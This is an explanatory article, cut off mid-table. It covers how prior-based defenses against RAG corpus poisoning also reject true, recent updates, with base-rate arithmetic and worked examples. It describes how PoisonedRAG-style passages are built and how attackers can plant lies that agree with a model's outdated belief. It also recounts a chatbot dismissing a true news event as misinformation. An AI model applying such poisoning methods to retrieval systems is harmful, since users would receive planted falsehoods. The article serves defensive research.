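# The Cost of Prior-Based Poisoning Defenses to Legitimate Knowledge Updates

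## Retrieval, poisoned documents and a model's own knowledge

Some AI systems search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the reply. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to plant a falsehood in the reply. A prior-based poisoning defense compares the retrieved text with what the model would have answered without it, and discounts text that disagrees. This stops many falsehoods, but it can also stop true text, because the world changes after a model's training ends and because models also learn many things wrong during training.

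### From question to answer

The look-it-up arrangement goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has three parts: a document collection, a search component (the retriever) and a language model that writes the answer. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, lay the process out step by step. Software first turns every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts about similar things. The user's question becomes an embedding too. The retriever compares it with the stored ones and returns the k closest documents, k being some small number such as five. The system adds these documents to the question and hands the bundle to the model, whose answer draws both on the documents and on whatever it absorbed in training. With q for the question, D for the collection, R for the retriever and G for the model, the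 answer y is

$$y = G(q, R(q, D))$$

No step in this procedure checks whether a document is true. A passage reaches the model because its embedding lies close to the question's.

People build such systems because a model on its own relies on its training text, which stops at some date, leaves out a great deal and contains mistakes. Arzanipour and colleagues note that a model without retrieval may confidently get today's NASDAQ price wrong, and that a collection can hold private material such as a hospital's patient records. How much retrieval helps depends on what the model already knows. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with and without retrieval. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, retrieval raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 71%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google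 queries, it barely changed the share, from 70% to 71%.

### The prior and its date

A model's prior is the answer it would give from its weights alone, with no retrieved text. Papers also call this parametric knowledge, because the weights are the parameters that training adjusts. We can say that a model "believes" its prior, meaning only that it gives this answer when asked the question without documents.

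A model's prior can be roughly dated by its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for a model that came out in September 2026, defines the cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of the company's latest models, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists May 18 and June 1, 2026 for two OpenAI models. In early December 2026, the newest models' knowledge is therefore about half a year old. Cheaper models can lag much further. In September, Anthropic's smallest current model still had a cutoff of February 2025.

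A model's stated cutoff can also be off in either direction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example of a model that knew of events up to a few months after its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) describes the opposite problem, where a model has a stated cutoff in 2023 but its knowledge of a particular resource, such as the tax code, may effectively stop in 2022. This happens partly because web-crawl dumps contain text whose date doesn't match the dump's own. Asking the model for its cutoff isn't reliable either. In the comparison in *LLMLagBench* (2025), the older Claude 3 Opus gave its own cutoff as 2021, while Anthropic stated August 2023. Sorting disagreements by whether an event falls before or after the cutoff is therefore imprecise.

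### Planting a document

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to the collection so that the retriever picks them up and the model gives a false answer. The attacker doesn't need to alter the retriever or the model. Zhou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits and fake news articles as ways to add such documents, and they cite a case in which ChatGPT retrieved tampered code from GitHub and someone lost about $2,500.

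A poisoned passage must be close to the question in embedding space and carry the false claim in a form that the model will repeat. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of the field by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes how PoisonedRAG, a widely studied attack, builds each passage from two segments, one for each purpose. The stock example in Zhou and colleagues' paper is the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", for which the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook".

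Researchers usually report two scores. The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. For M questions, with r<sub>i</sub> the false answer that the attacker wants to question q<sub>i</sub> and P the set of poisoned passages,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\,G(q_i, R(q_i, D \cup P)) = r_i\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. (Arzanipour and colleagues use a looser test, under which an attack succeeds as soon as the retriever returns a poisoned passage, whatever the model then does with it.) The other score, clean accuracy, is the share of questions that the system answers correctly when nobody has poisoned anything. A defense needs both. A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero, which is why Zhou and colleagues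 set the goal as the lowest attack success rate that keeps accuracy above some floor.

Undefended systems lose much of their accuracy when documents are poisoned. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a clean accuracy of 71%. One PoisonedRAG passage per question reduced accuracy to 26%, with an attack success rate of 73%. At a poison rate of 40%, accuracy was 4% and the attack success rate was 93%. The larger GPT-4o held up better against a single passage, falling from 76% to 56%, but still gave the attacker's answer 39% of the time. These figures are useful for comparing results within one paper, but much less useful for comparing results across papers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and warn that the headline success rates rest on different targets, attacker budgets and assumptions.

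Language models often abandon a correct answer when they are given false documents. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested this with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. It looked only at the questions each model answered correctly without documents, 74 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama-3.1-8B, and then supplied three passages with each question. When all three were false, both models gave up the right answer in about 57% of cases. In one example, a correct answer of 86 billion neurons in a human brain became 97 billion after the model read misleading passages. However, when the three passages came from Wikipedia and were picked to support the right answer, the models still dropped it 38% and 42% of the time, which Yigit-Sert attributes partly to noise in automatic retrieval. The false content therefore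 accounts for only roughly 15 to 19 points of the 57%. That is still enough to make a defense that keeps a model to what it knows appealing.

### What a defense can go by

The crudest defense is to look for text that reads oddly. Zhou and colleagues tried this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and the values for clean and poisoned passages overlapped heavily. Xu and colleagues see the same trend across the literature, where recent attacks produce fluent passages that fit the collection but many defenses still rely on poisoned text standing out. So a defense needs evidence about whether the claim is true or whether the document was written to deceive. Both surveys sort defenses by the stage at which they act, but the kind of evidence a defense uses matters more to whether true corrections are accepted. There are three main kinds.

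Some defenses against poisoned documents use the model's prior, meaning its own internal knowledge, to judge retrieved passages. A prior check is any step that discounts or discards a passage because it disagrees with the prior. TrustRAG and Astute RAG, two well-known defenses, both have the model weigh its own knowledge against the passages. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) includes a blunter method as a baseline. A first prompt has the model label the whole retrieved set dangerous or safe. If the label is "dangerous", a second prompt has the model answer from internal knowledge alone, which discards every retrieved document, including the unpoisoned ones.

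Defenses can also check whether the retrieved passages agree with one another. If four passages name one person and a fifth names someone else, the fifth looks suspect, and the check doesn't need to use the model's own knowledge. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG broadly work this way. The method relies on clean passages outnumbering poisoned ones, and *RAGSentinel* (2026), a recent defense of this type, explicitly requires that fewer than half of the retrieved documents be poisoned. The method also requires that someone has written down the correct information. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, found that comparing several sources substantially reduced the adoption of poisoned claims when correct competing documents existed, but helped much less when they did not.

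The remaining kind is facts about the source: who published the page, when, and how it came into the collection. Some systems weight passages by the credibility of their origin, and others keep cryptographic records that tie an answer to its evidence. This approach has been little studied. By Xu and colleagues' count, 42 of 64 attack papers poison the collection before retrieval, but only 4 of 56 defense papers put their main control at that stage. *Poisoned Playbooks* also points out that an attacker can earn credibility first by publishing harmless material for a while.

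Many defenses mix these. TrustRAG, for one, removes suspicious clusters of near-identical passages before its prior check runs.

### The new head of the agency

Suppose a model's training leads it to answer that A heads a government agency. When a user asks who heads the agency, the retriever returns a page that names B.

Somebody may have written the page to pass B off as the head of the agency, for example to lend weight to forged letters. Or the agency may have appointed B after A resigned last month, which would make the page an ordinary news item. Researchers call both cases knowledge conflicts, meaning that the prior and the retrieved text support different answers. The second case is also a legitimate update, which is a true retrieved claim that contradicts the prior because the world changed or the prior was wrong.

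The question and the model's prior are the same in both cases, and a skilled forger can make the page identical too. A check based only on disagreement between the page and the prior must therefore treat both cases the same way. If it rejects the page, it blocks the forgery, but the model will also answer that A is still in charge after A has left. If it accepts the page, the model will report a real appointment correctly but will also repeat a forged one.

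Counting passages does not obviously solve the problem. In the week after the appointment, the collection may hold one page that names B and a dozen older ones that name A. A majority vote would then reject the correct page just as it would reject a forged one. Facts about the source might distinguish a real update from a forgery, since a forger may be unable to publish on the agency's own website.

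Recency doesn't show that a claim is honest, either. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions to popular chatbots and search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the questions drew on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did well, but the AI summaries on some search engines gave more cause for caution. These narratives are relevant to the agency example because they were as recent as genuine news.

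### Which true text is at risk

Recent events are the obvious case. In January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and when a journalist asked ChatGPT about it hours later, it replied that the capture "didn't happen". Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, records that ChatGPT went on to attribute the confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". It described a true report in terms that would fit a poisoned one. That version had a cutoff of September 2024, but Columbia Journalism Review doubts that the cutoff fully explains the error. A fixed cutoff should produce stale answers every time, and the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, did not find that.

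Corrections of old errors are at risk even if nothing in the world has changed. Perhaps A was only ever the deputy head of the agency, and the model learned the mistake in training. Such errors are fairly common. Without documents, GPT-4o failed to answer 26 of Yigit-Sert's 100 questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B failed on 51. On any of these questions, the model's prior may contradict a passage with the right answer, and a prior check would count that contradiction against the passage.

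Models seldom learn long-tail facts reliably because so little is written about them. If the agency is a rural drainage board, the model may never have come across its chairman, yet it may well produce a name when asked, and nothing in the name marks it as a guess. A check that treats this name as the model's knowledge weighs a guess against what may be the only page on the subject.

The problem is worse for private and specialist knowledge, because the documents may never have been public. A company's internal directory can name an acting head whom no training set mentions. A hospital's notes can record a treatment that differs from the usual one for good reason, while the model's prior reflects what hospitals do in general. In fast-moving specialist fields, the prior is also out of date. *Poisoned Playbooks* describes how restricting the outside material a security agent may use makes the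 agent harder to poison but less useful in fast-moving work, where it needs that material most.

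## How a prior check accepts or rejects a passage

A prior check elicits the model's prior in a form that can be compared with the retrieved passages, compares the two, and chooses an answer. In most published checks, the model does each step itself in response to prompts, and no separate program counts votes or looks anything up. This makes the checks easy to add to an existing system, but it also lets a single outdated belief affect every step.

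### Astute RAG

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *ASTUTE RAG*, address bad search results in general, including poisoned passages. They collected 1,042 questions with ten passages each from Google Search, and roughly 70% of the passages didn't directly contain the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the passages conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. The model's own knowledge was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%, so a system that always used the same source would get about half of them wrong. Astute RAG got about 80% of them right.

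The method begins by having the model write down what it knows about the question. With q for the question, M for the model, p<sub>gen</sub> for the prompt and m̂ for the largest number of passages allowed, the result is a list I of "internal" passages:

$$I = M(p_{gen}, q, \hat{m})$$

The list can be empty, because the prompt lets the model reply "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The default limit, m̂, is one passage per question. With that limit, Claude wrote 0.69 passages per question on average, so it wrote nothing for about 31% of the questions. With a higher limit, it wrote 1.24 per question, and accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.0%.

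Next, the system adds the internal passages to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external retrieval. The model merges passages that agree into one short document, keeps conflicting claims in separate documents and leaves out anything irrelevant. It records each new document's source and the numbers of the original passages. The system can repeat this step on its own output, but Wang and colleagues found that extra rounds helped less and less, and they use one round by default.

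Finally, the model proposes one answer per group, gives each a confidence score and selects the answer with the best support. With a single round, sorting and choosing happen in the same prompt, p<sub>ans</sub>, so the final answer a is

$$a = M(p_{ans}, q, \langle D_0, S_0 \rangle), \qquad D_0 = E \oplus I$$

where ⊕ joins the two lists. There is no formula for the confidence score. The prompt asks the model to base it on "the credibility and agreement of the information", and the model writes out a percentage as it would write any other text.

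In one of the paper's examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage incorrectly named Zachary Levi. Four retrieved pages correctly named Jason Lee, and another was in the same group as the model's passage. The model gave Lee 95% and Levi 25%, and its explanation for the low score was partly that its memory conflicted with the external sources. In the other example, about the Best Actor Oscar in the year of *Titanic*, the model's memory and one retrieved page both gave Jack Nicholson as the winner. The other pages named no winner. The model gave Nicholson 100%, whereas ordinary RAG had produced no answer.

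*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tests a different version of this Astute RAG procedure, which splits the work into three prompts and gives each merged document a group number. The last prompt has the model answer from the merged documents, without confidence scores.

### TrustRAG's second stage

TrustRAG's second stage, which runs after suspicious clusters are removed, follows the same plan but favors the prior more. Zhou and colleagues have the model write one passage from memory, in fewer than 50 words, at temperature 0. Temperature sets how random each word choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. They use a single passage because drawing several at different temperatures may introduce made-up material. The model may again reply "I don't know". As a side effect, a model that assigns A only slightly more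 probability than B will usually write a passage about A, with no sign that B was nearly as likely.

Astute RAG and TrustRAG differ more in consolidation, when the model combines its own passage with the retrieved ones. Astute RAG puts conflicting claims in separate groups. TrustRAG's prompt tells the model to favor the most consistent documents and to exclude "irrelevant or conflicting documents", documents that look like instructions, and documents that give a specific answer without context. The last rule suits PoisonedRAG's passages, which tend to state the false answer without context, but it could also exclude a genuine notice of an appointment, which may be just as short and lacking in context.

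The last step, self-assessment, puts the question, the consolidated external text and the model's own passage into one prompt. The prompt warns that the external information may not be trustworthy, and tells the model to judge its reliability and then give the best answer it can from that judgment and its own knowledge. The prompt does not warn that the model's own knowledge may be out of date. The model's own passage also appears twice, first among the documents for consolidation and then separately in the final prompt.

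A later defense, *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), has the model check whether each retrieved document fits the question, agrees with the other retrieved documents and is compatible with the model's internal knowledge. The model then labels the document poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and uses only trustworthy documents in the answer. A legitimate update fails the test against internal knowledge by definition, and it may well fail the test against the other documents too if most of them are old. *SeCon-RAG* sets no rule for a document that does well on one test and badly on another, so the model decides how to weigh the results.

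### Putting a number on disagreement

A numerical check can set a limit on how much disagreement to accept by comparing probabilities, which is not possible with prompts alone. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, built such a check to select which user claims a model should learn as it continues training. The same arithmetic could screen claims from retrieved passages.

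A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let x be the start of a sentence, such as "The head of the agency is", and let y be a possible ending. The score s(y) is the average negative log-probability per token:

$$s(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the ending, and y<sub><t</sub> stands for the tokens before the t-th. A high score means that the model finds the ending improbable. The gap g compares the claim with ŷ, the answer that the model itself gives when it takes the most probable token at every step:

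$$g = s(\text{claim}) - s(\hat{y}), \qquad \text{hold the claim back if } g \ge 6$$

The logarithm is natural, so the gap is measured in nats. A gap of 6 means the claim's tokens are, on geometric average, about 400 times (e<sup>6</sup> ≈ 403) less probable than those of the model's own answer.

Subtracting the score of the model's own answer adjusts for the model's uncertainty. If the model has no strong prediction about who holds a post, it gives every name a low probability, including its own answer, so the gap stays fairly small. The table shows this calculation for the agency and the rural drainage board, using invented probabilities and two-token names.

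| Post | Model's own answer: token probabilities | s | Name on the page: token probabilities | s | Gap g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.0001 and 0.01 | 6.91 | 6.74 | Held back |
| Chairman of the drainage board | 0.05 and 0.3 | 2.10 | 0.001 and 0.02 | 5.41 | 3.31 | Accepted |

These gaps are realistic in size. With the smallest of their three models, Metales and Grabenheinrich found a median gap of 3.2 for true claims about invented people, whom the model couldn't know, and 8.2 for false claims about things it did know. A check based on the gap can therefore treat the drainage board better than one based on a written passage, because the model often gives a guess lower probabilities than firm knowledge. The gap doesn't help with the agency, since B gets 6.74 whether the appointment is real or forged.

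Because the score is averaged over tokens, the outcome can also depend on the length of a name and how the model splits it. Suppose that B has a long name with four tokens, and that the model gives the first a probability of only 0.0001 but, given the first, gives each of the other three 0.9. The score for the claim is then only 2.38 and the gap about 2.2, so the check accepts the name even though its first token is just as unlikely.

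The results also depend on which model scores the claims. Metales and Grabenheinrich first used the version that was still learning, and in a pilot it held back 46% of true claims because training had made it overconfident about patterns it had just learned. Switching to the original model solved that problem, but it means the check compares every claim with the original model's prior, however much the model in training has learned since.

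In their design, a claim with a large gap goes to review instead of being discarded, so a true claim may only be delayed. That works for a system that decides overnight what to learn. A system that has to answer a user within seconds usually has nobody to review the page, so holding it back has the same effect as rejecting it. Measuring the gap also requires access to the model's token probabilities, while Astute RAG needs only the model's text output.

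### Warning the model

The weakest form of prior check is sceptical prompting. The system gives the model the retrieved text with a warning that some of it may be false, and leaves the model to judge which parts are. The model doesn't have to write down its prior, so no one can inspect the comparison. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG both include such a warning in their final prompts, in addition to their other steps.

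*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a check that relies on little besides the model's prior beliefs. It protects an AI agent's memory, which consists of short notes saved from earlier conversations. The system retrieves the ten notes most similar to the question and sends each one to the model separately, with a warning that some notes may be untrustworthy or planted. The model answers TRUST or DROP, and the system leaves out every note marked DROP.

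The model sees neither the question nor the conversation that the note came from, so it judges the note mostly by its wording and whether its content sounds right. For a note such as "B now heads the agency", sounding right largely means agreeing with the prior. The model judges a note afresh each time the system retrieves it, so it can drop the same true note from many answers. Although this mechanism is weak, a note it drops is as absent from the answer as one that TrustRAG excludes.

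### Where the true page drops out

Suppose the agency really did appoint B last week, and the retriever returns five pages: the announcement, two older pages that name A as head, and two pages about the agency's budget. None of these pages is poisoned, but the defense can still reject the announcement at any of five points.

1. The model writes its outdated belief down as a confident passage. It has seen A's name in connection with the agency many times, so it has no reason to reply "I don't know", and it writes that A heads the agency. The sentence is in the present tense and has no date on it. Once it is on the page, nothing distinguishes it from current information except its source label.

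2. The memory passage counts as an extra source for A, although it isn't an independent one. The model learned about A from older web pages, possibly the same ones that the retriever has just returned, so their agreement is weak evidence. The extra source can still be decisive. If the search had found one old page and one new page, the two names would be level, and the memory passage would put A ahead by two to one.

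3. Older pages join the same group. An outdated page is often as similar to the question as a current one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where the question is almost equally close to both versions. In the agency's case, A now has two pages and the memory passage, and B has one page.

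4. A filter may remove the announcement before the model chooses an answer. TrustRAG's consolidation prompt calls for excluding conflicting documents, and the announcement is the one that conflicts with the rest. SeCon-RAG may mark it as conflicting, and the numerical check would hold it back with its gap of 6.74. After any of these, the final step receives only text about A, with no sign that there was a disagreement. Astute RAG avoids this particular loss, since B's page stays in a group of its own.

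5. The model chooses by its own assessment of reliability. In Astute RAG it gives a higher confidence score to the group with more agreement, which is A's. In TrustRAG, if the announcement has survived that far, the model weighs it under a prompt that casts doubt on external information and says nothing against memory.

This can happen without any step malfunctioning. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade Astute RAG's intermediate steps, and it judged the grouping correct in 98.2% of cases and the confidence scores in 95.0%. But the grader only checked whether the groups matched the input and whether the scores matched the groups. According to its instructions, both can be correct while the answer is wrong. In the agency example, a grader could reasonably accept both the grouping and a high score for A.

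The outcome depends a lot on how many pages report the change. In the *Chipmunks* example, four pages were enough to outweigh the model's memory and the page that agreed with it. A month after the appointment, several newspapers and reference sites may name B, and the same check would then probably accept B. So the loss should be worst in the first days after a change, and it may last much longer for subjects that few people write about.

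A capable model may also accept the announcement even if the defense isn't designed to help it do so. If the page mentions that B took over from A last week, the older pages don't contradict it, because they were correct when they were published. The prompts in Astute RAG and TrustRAG don't include instructions to consider dates, but they don't prevent the model from doing so.

### Design features that limit the loss

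Permission to write no passage helps most when the model can detect that it lacks a fact. If it replies "I don't know" about the drainage board, it adds no false source. How well this works depends on how reliably the model detects such gaps. Claude wrote a passage for about 69% of the questions, but without retrieval it answered only 54.5% of them correctly. If its passages gave the same answers as it did without retrieval, at least a fifth of the passages supported a wrong answer. The permission does very little for the agency, because the model's information is old but the model isn't uncertain about A.

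Source labels let the model discount its own passage, as it did with Zachary Levi. When Wang and colleagues ran Astute RAG without the labels, overall accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.6%, or about six questions out of 1,042. These figures match their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The labels helped most on Natural Questions, where accuracy was 50.2% with them and 48.1% without. On TriviaQA, the system did slightly better without them, at 82.3% against 81.6%. Labels plausibly matter more when a fact has changed, but this comparison doesn't separate such questions from the rest. A label could also work against a true page if the prompt treats "external" as a reason for suspicion.

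Another way to protect the announcement is to have the model read it separately from the other documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MADAM-RAG, which gives each retrieved document to a separate copy of the model. Each copy answers the question using only its document. In the paper's main example, a model could easily overlook a single page about a professor named Michael Jordan among pages about the basketball player. With MADAM-RAG, the copy that has the professor's page reports his year of birth regardless of what the other pages contain. Another call to the model then summarizes all the answers. The copies read the summary and may revise their answers over several rounds.

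The agency's announcement would at least produce one answer of "B" in the first round. The protection weakens in later rounds because the copy with the announcement receives a summary in which the other copies support A. In the paper's tests, the competing methods did worse as the number of documents behind each answer became more uneven. MADAM-RAG reduced this drop but left a substantial gap.

Leaving out the prior would be the simplest way to prevent the first two losses on the list, but the prior improves both ordinary performance and resistance to poisoning. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordinary RAG scored 53.7%. Wang, Wan and colleagues found that filtering irrelevant material out of the retrieved passages raised this only to 54.8%, while adding the model's own passage before filtering raised it to 57.9%. Astute RAG's grouping and comparison brought it to 59.2%, so most of the improvement came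 from including the prior. The effect on poisoning is larger. When Zhou and colleagues removed the internal passage from TrustRAG, using Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with a poison rate of 20%, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 34%.

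## Why disagreement cannot separate a correction from a lie

Poisoned claims and legitimate updates both contradict the prior, so the chance that a page that contradicts it is a legitimate update depends on how common each is for that kind of question. Comparing the page with the prior doesn't show how common either is.

### How likely a contradiction is to be true

Take one kind of question, and suppose the retriever returns one claim that answers it. Let u be the chance that this claim is a true update and a the chance that it is poisoned. Assume for now that any other claim is true and agrees with the prior. A disagreement then comes up with probability u + a, and

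$$P(\text{true update} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{u}{u+a}$$

Countries rarely change their capitals, so suppose u is 0.001 for a claim about which city is the capital. If one claim in a hundred is poisoned, a is 0.01, and the formula gives a probability of 0.001/0.011, or about 9%, that a page contradicting the model reports a real change. The page is probably false. Football clubs change coaches often, and the model's knowledge is some months old, so suppose u is 0.2 for a claim about who coaches a club. With a still at 0.01, the probability is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, so the contradiction is almost certainly a real change.

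These values are invented, but real facts do differ widely in how often they change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, examined 200 changes to the entries of Premier League footballers in Wikidata, a free database of facts. Real events, such as transfers, accounted for 17% of the changes to a player's team but none of the changes to the country a player represents. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) follows facts through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. The median fact lasted 99 days, while categories and identifiers never changed. That study counts edits of every sort, so its figures overstate how quickly facts change in the real world.

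The value of u also grows as the model's knowledge ages. If agency heads leave at random after five years on average, u is about 0.1 for a model whose knowledge is six months old and about 0.3 for one whose knowledge is 22 months old.

Security researchers have long warned against ignoring such numbers, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins. The journal version, Axelsson (2000), gives a medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly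 flags 1% of harmless events. With one attack per hundred harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. Unlike these tests, a check that measures only disagreement can't distinguish lies from updates at all, so the share of lies among the claims it flags depends only on how common each is.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula's main assumption is that the prior was right at the knowledge cutoff. If the model was already wrong with some small probability e, then pages that correct its mistakes also disagree with it, and the share of disagreements that are true becomes roughly

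$$\frac{u+e}{u+e+a}$$

With u at 0.001 and a at 0.01 as before, an e of 0.05 raises the share of contradictions that are honest from 9% to 84%. A current model is unlikely to be wrong about 5% of capitals, but it could easily be wrong about 5% of the birthplaces of minor politicians. Most contradictions about those birthplaces would then be honest, even though a birthplace never changes. Across Shrinivasan and Razniewski's whole sample, only 9% of changes came from the world changing, while 29% were corrections and 62% were late additions. However, a correction in Wikidata can be as trivial as adjusting a footballer's height by a few millimetres.

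The formula also leaves out honest mistakes in the retrieved text. Wang and colleagues planted no false text when they counted conflicts for Astute RAG, so a was close to zero, and the formula would predict that the retrieved text was right in nearly every conflict. It was right in only 52.6% of them, and Claude's prior was right in the other 47.4%. Across all questions, the retrieved text was right and the model wrong on about 10%, and the reverse was true on about 9%. If an attacker poisoned one question in a hundred, the split would only move to roughly half and half.

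That count is limited evidence about updates for two reasons. Wang and colleagues recorded a conflict only when exactly one side was right, so the count leaves out cases where both were wrong in different ways. Their four question sets also date from 2015 to 2023, while the model came out in 2024, so few of the model's errors can be due to later events. Most must be things it had learned wrongly or never learned, and the 52.6% mostly reflects errors of those kinds.

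An attacker can also plant a lie that agrees with the prior. After B takes over the agency, someone who wants to keep using A's name can publish a page listing A as its current head. This page matches the model's outdated belief, so a prior check is more likely to accept it.

### Gain and loss per question

Suppose that a system without a check always follows the retrieved claim, and that a system with one falls back on the prior whenever it rejects the claim. Rejecting a lie then turns a wrong answer into a right one, and rejecting an update turns a right answer into a wrong one. Let r<sub>l</sub> be the share of lies that the check rejects and r<sub>u</sub> the share of updates. The change in the share of correct answers is

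$$\text{net effect} = a \cdot r_l - u \cdot r_u$$

The result is positive when the rejected claims include more lies than updates. We can take real rejection rates from Metales and Grabenheinrich, whose check on the probability gap rejected 77% of lies about known facts and 75% of updates. The table applies these rates to the capital and the coach, and adds a case in which a betting fraud has spread many false reports about the coach across the web.

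| Question | u | a | Disagreements that are updates | Change in correct answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% | +7 |
| Coach of a football club | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | −142 |
| Coach, during the betting fraud | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% | +81 |

So the same check, with the same error rates, helps with questions about capitals but does a lot of damage with questions about coaches. When the two are mixed and a is 0.01 for both, the check does more harm than good once about 5% of the questions are about coaches. A test with only questions about capitals would show a small gain and no harm.

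Tuning the check doesn't solve this. When r<sub>l</sub> and r<sub>u</sub> are about equal, the net effect is roughly r(a − u), where r is the common rate. A stricter or looser threshold changes r, which changes the size of the gain or loss but not its sign.

Repeating a lie may be worse than giving an outdated answer. In the coach example, it would have to be about 20 times as bad for the check to prevent as much harm as it causes. That is plausible when the question is which bank account to pay, but hard to believe for a question about football. The formula is also hard to apply with precision, because operators rarely know *a* and attackers can choose questions where they expect to succeed.

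### Whether the size of the disagreement helps

So far the check has only registered that the page and the prior disagree. It could also measure how strongly they disagree, and perhaps lies tend to disagree more. For any piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{update} \mid E)}{P(\text{lie} \mid E)} = \frac{u}{a} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{update})}{P(E \mid \text{lie})}$$

The evidence shifts the odds between an update and a lie only if it is more common with one than with the other. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use the same decomposition to ask whether the retrieved text or the model is right when they conflict. They prove that if a measure of disagreement is statistically independent of which source is right, using it can't improve on the best rule that ignores it.

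Pham Van and Tran then tested whether a real measure behaves this way. AdaCAD compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the retrieved text, and leans toward the text more when the two differ more. It treats disagreement as a reason to trust the text, the opposite of what a prior check does. Pham Van and Tran kept each question fixed and changed only the facts supplied with it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the measured difference was 0.069 higher on average when the supplied facts were wrong, so it did detect conflicts. But among the wrong contexts, it averaged 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, a gap within the margin of error. When the model knew the answer and the context was wrong, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time, against 20% for ordinary prompting.

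The same study shows that always preferring either source fails in some cases. Each method's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, methods that follow the supplied facts, or leave the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 when those facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG avoided such low scores when the facts were wrong, but scored only 40 when they were right.

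Pham Van and Tran's own system asks the operator how often the retrieved text is right and combines the answer with evidence about how sure the model is of each fact. It did better than the fixed methods at most mixtures of right and wrong text. But when the supplied facts were right, it scored 16 points lower than ordinary prompting on 56 questions about organizations, such as who owns or runs a company. Pham Van and Tran attribute this to outdated memory. With so few questions, the true loss could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points, but it occurs on facts with a high u, as the formula predicts.

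### Lies and updates in the same test

Metales and Grabenheinrich compared lies and updates directly. They froze the original weights of three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained a small add-on for each on a stream of short claims. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, such as a birthplace or a profession, which no model could have known. It also contained 171 lies, about half concerning the invented people and the rest contradicting real facts that the model knew. The lies about real facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs real facts with false alternatives.

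Metales and Grabenheinrich then added 100 legitimate updates. To make them, they took more of CounterFact's false alternatives and declared them true within the experiment, as if the world had changed. They filtered by the probability gap, with its threshold of 6 nats.

They report how well the gap separates lies from true claims as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly drawn lie has a larger gap than a randomly drawn true claim. Suppose three lies have gaps of 8, 7 and 5, and two true claims have gaps of 6 and 3. The lie has the larger gap in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect sorting gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC describes only the ranking, and the errors in practice depend on the threshold for holding a claim back. In this example, holding back every claim with a gap of 6 or more would stop two of the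 three lies and one of the two true claims.

The AUC for separating lies about known facts from true new facts was 0.78 to 0.83 across the three models. For separating the same kind of lie from legitimate updates, it was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.56), which is indistinguishable from chance.

| Claim | True? | Does it contradict something the model knows? | Share held back, across three models |
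|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the model already knows | Yes | No | 17–20% |
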